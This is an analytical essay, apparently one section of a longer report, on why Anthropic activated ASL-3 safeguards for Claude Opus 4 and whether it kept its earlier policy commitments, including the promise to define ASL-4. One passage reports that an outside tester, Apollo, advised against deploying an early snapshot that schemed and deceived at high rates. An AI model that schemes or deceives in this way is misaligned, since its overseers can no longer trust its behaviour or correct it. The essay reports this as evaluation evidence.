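In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic predicted that the ASL-3 requirements would be "difficult, binding constraints". Good preparation partly explains why meeting them turned out to be simpler than expected, but Anthropic had also changed the requirements.

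| Subject | September 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When stronger security must be ready | Before training continues past the point where tests for ASL-3 give a warning | When a model requires ASL-3, with interim measures if it is late |
| Tests by human attackers | World-class experts must fail to get information that significantly enables a catastrophe | Realistic attackers must be highly unlikely to get such information consistently |
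| State hackers | Must face significant expense to steal the weights | Programmes that target Anthropic are out of scope |

The change in timing matters most. Under the 2023 rule, if a model's test results triggered the ASL-3 requirements, Anthropic would have had to stop training it until the security was in place. The 2025 rule allowed Anthropic to finish the model while still building the safeguards. Anthropic may have had much of the security in place before launch, but the later rule made an expensive pause less likely.

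### Testing the explanations

The three explanations lead to different expectations about what Anthropic would do.

| | Mainly caution | Mainly marketing | Mainly an easy call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch date | Slips if the safeguards are late | Holds, with plenty of publicity | Holds |
| Revenue | Anthropic accepts losses if necessary | The warning brings in customers | Little is at stake |
| Disclosure | Includes doubts and embarrassing results | Stresses how powerful the model is | No clear expectation |
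| Later conduct | Safeguards stay even when they are costly | Warnings continue, whatever happens to the safeguards | Cheap safeguards stay and costly promises go |

There is no public sign that Anthropic delayed the launch. It was still finishing the safeguards earlier in May, and its bounty programme for the new classifiers ended four days before the release. Anthropic does not appear to have said whether it held the model until the safeguards were ready or hurried the safeguards to meet a date it had already chosen. A developer that prepares early enough has no need to delay, so the launch date is weak evidence either way.

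There is also no evidence that Anthropic gave up much revenue. Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year at the time, according to Perrigo, and the company has not published an estimate of lost sales. Kaplan hoped to show that Anthropic could restrain itself "without taking an economic hit", because that would encourage other companies to do the same. Anthropic did, however, spend money on security and computing that no law required. If it had only wanted good publicity, it could have spent less, since few customers would ever ask about limits on outgoing data.

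Anthropic's disclosures are the best evidence against a purely promotional motive. Besides the biology results, the system card contained the company's first detailed assessment of whether a model might pursue goals of its own. Anthropic also published a recommendation from Apollo, an outside tester, not to deploy an early snapshot that schemed and deceived at high rates. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* praised the system card overall but found it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again to test the final version.

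Other developers disclosed less about biological risk. Ho and Berg found that Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's tests of Llama 4 were even less comprehensive than OpenAI's. OpenAI's biology section for o3 and o4-mini also appeared substantially shorter than those for its earlier models.

Anthropic also reported that every plan in its trial contained a critical failure, and it decided on the same day that Claude Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3 protections. If it had only wanted attention, it could have left out the failures and put both models under ASL-3. But Kaplan's remark to TIME about synthesising something like COVID was more frightening than the system card.

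Anthropic's later conduct best fits an easy call, though it also gives some support to caution. Anthropic kept the classifiers and extended them to nearly every new model, even though it had reserved the right to remove them. By then they had become much cheaper to run. It dropped its promise to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready, and a pause could have been extremely expensive. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen".

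GovAI thought it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow. But it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. An unnamed safety researcher at a leading AI company had predicted something similar in February 2024, telling the journalist Garrison Lovely that voluntary policies work only until competitive pressure takes over.

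Anthropic did accept a visible downside in a later decision. Its broad biology filter on Claude Fable 5 annoyed the scientists it hoped to win as customers, though the filter was also a way to avoid delaying the release.

### Where the explanations are compatible

Anthropic designed its policy so that caution would also make commercial sense. It argued to Perrigo that the policy gives it a financial reason to build safeguards in time, because it could lose customers if it could not release a model. It also said the policy creates a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have the best safety systems. That competition works only if customers and rivals hear about the safeguards. A company that sincerely believed this would prepare early, keep costs low and publicise what it had done.

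If the safeguards were little burden to Anthropic, it did not make a large sacrifice by activating them. And if it exaggerated the danger to sell the model, it was not honestly reporting that it couldn't rule the danger out. Epoch AI's verdict that the activation was "largely justified" counts in Anthropic's favour on the question of honesty, because Ho and Berg reached it despite being sceptical of the tests. But their verdict covers the decision, not everything Anthropic said about it in public.

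### The promise to define ASL-4

Lovely made a more specific accusation on launch day in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. He wrote that Anthropic had promised not to release an ASL-3 model until it had worked out what ASL-4 meant, and that its current policy did not publicly define ASL-4.

Anthropic made the promise in several forms in its 2023 policy. The broadest was to "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". A more precise one was to define, before it first trained ASL-3 models, the capabilities that call for ASL-4 and the tests that would give early warning of them.

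In version 2.2, Anthropic expected the higher weapons threshold, CBRN-4, to require ASL-4, but left the ASL-4 safeguards for "a future update". It promised only to describe the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and in any case before training or deploying a model that reached that threshold.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision that changed how the levels work. After he published the article, the company told him that its current policy does define capability thresholds for ASL-4, and he added this to the article. Evan Hubinger, who leads Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, called the claim "false". He named CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 as the thresholds and said Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 against both before release.

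Whether Anthropic did what it had promised depends on which part of the definition is at issue.

- **Capabilities.** Anthropic had defined these for weapons. According to its Anthropic version history, it added the threshold on 31 March 2025, less than eight weeks before the release. Hubinger's other example is weaker. Under version 2.2, AI R&D-4 calls for ASL-3 security and a written safety case, and it is the next threshold, AI R&D-5, that calls for at least ASL-4 security.
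- **Warning tests.** Anthropic ran tests for CBRN-4 and described them in the system card, but the policy did not set them out. At least one had no clear pass mark. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had settled on the tests before it trained the model.
- **Safeguards.** Anthropic had not defined these. The more precise versions of the promise do not mention them. But a footnote to the 2023 policy explains that a numbered level refers primarily to a set of safety measures, so a reader could reasonably expect a definition of ASL-4 to include its safeguards.

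Lovely's original claim was too broad, because part of ASL-4 was public. The corrected version is accurate, since Anthropic had published a general threshold but not the detailed warning tests it had once promised.

One reader of the article asked whether Anthropic had technically kept the promise, since it never determined that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3. The 2023 wording gives this defence little support. The promise took effect once a model set off the tests for ASL-3, and Anthropic had designed those tests to give a warning before the model became dangerous. A better defence is that Anthropic had dropped the promise in March 2025, so it did not break the policy in force that May.

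That defence leads to a different criticism, that Anthropic removed a promise just before it would have applied. The spokesperson's reference to October 2024 does not fully answer this, because the revision that dropped the commitment came five months later. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* noted after the October revision that the policy also promised to record any changes in a change log. Lovely found that the main version history did not explicitly mention the removal. Anthropic had disclosed it in a marked-up PDF linked from the same page, where few people would notice it.

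Lovely also pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board consults on policy changes, seemed to be behind schedule in appointing directors. It was supposed to have appointed three of the five by November 2024, but Anthropic's website still listed only four directors in total. Anthropic had not answered his question about this when he published.

The missing definition probably made little difference to the safety of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic judged to be below CBRN-4. It mattered more later, when Anthropic struggled to rule out CBRN-4 for newer models and had no finished ASL-4 standard to apply.

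### What other developers did

On 17 July 2025, eight weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology under its own safety framework. ChatGPT agent is a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. Like Anthropic, OpenAI presented the step as a precaution.

By late August, according to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind and xAI were also saying that their strongest models might have dangerous abilities in biology. This was a marked change for xAI. In June, Ho and Berg had found no public information about whether the company tested for biological risk.

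Meta was not among the four companies Stein-Perlman named. It had tested Llama 4 for biological risk, but it let people download the model's weights, so they could run it without classifiers. Anthropic had warned in its 2023 policy that releasing the weights of a model with ASL-3 abilities might make it "difficult or impossible" for the model to pass the required attack tests.

### Influence or similar models at the same time

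Anthropic claims some of the credit for these changes. It says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy, and that some companies have since built biological weapons classifiers like those in ASL-3. GovAI agrees that Anthropic was the first to publish such a framework and counts 11 companies that followed.

The order of events makes it plausible that Anthropic influenced the frameworks, but there were other causes. Anthropic built its policy on METR's proposal, which was available to everyone. Governments were also asking for such commitments, and Anthropic cites promises companies made to the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

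The release of Claude Opus 4 is less likely to have caused OpenAI's decision in July. Classifiers take months to develop, so OpenAI had probably begun work on its safeguards before May. Adler points out that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a reasoning model in January 2025, only four months after OpenAI had previewed its own leading reasoning model. If companies are that close together and have similar thresholds, they will reach those thresholds within months of each other even if none copies the others.

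But similar abilities do not explain everything. Ho and Berg considered OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, yet OpenAI did not raise its safeguards for o4-mini as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4. Perhaps o4-mini was weaker in biology, or ChatGPT agent was more worrying because it could use a computer. Anthropic's decision may also have made it easier for OpenAI to take the same step, or harder for it to explain why it hadn't. Results for o4-mini on Anthropic's planning trial would help to separate these explanations, but no one has published any.

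The case that outside pressure played a part is somewhat stronger for xAI. A company can test a model of any capability for biological risk and publish the results, so better models alone do not explain why xAI began to discuss the risk that summer. The pressure may have come from Anthropic's example, from OpenAI's, or from governments and critics.
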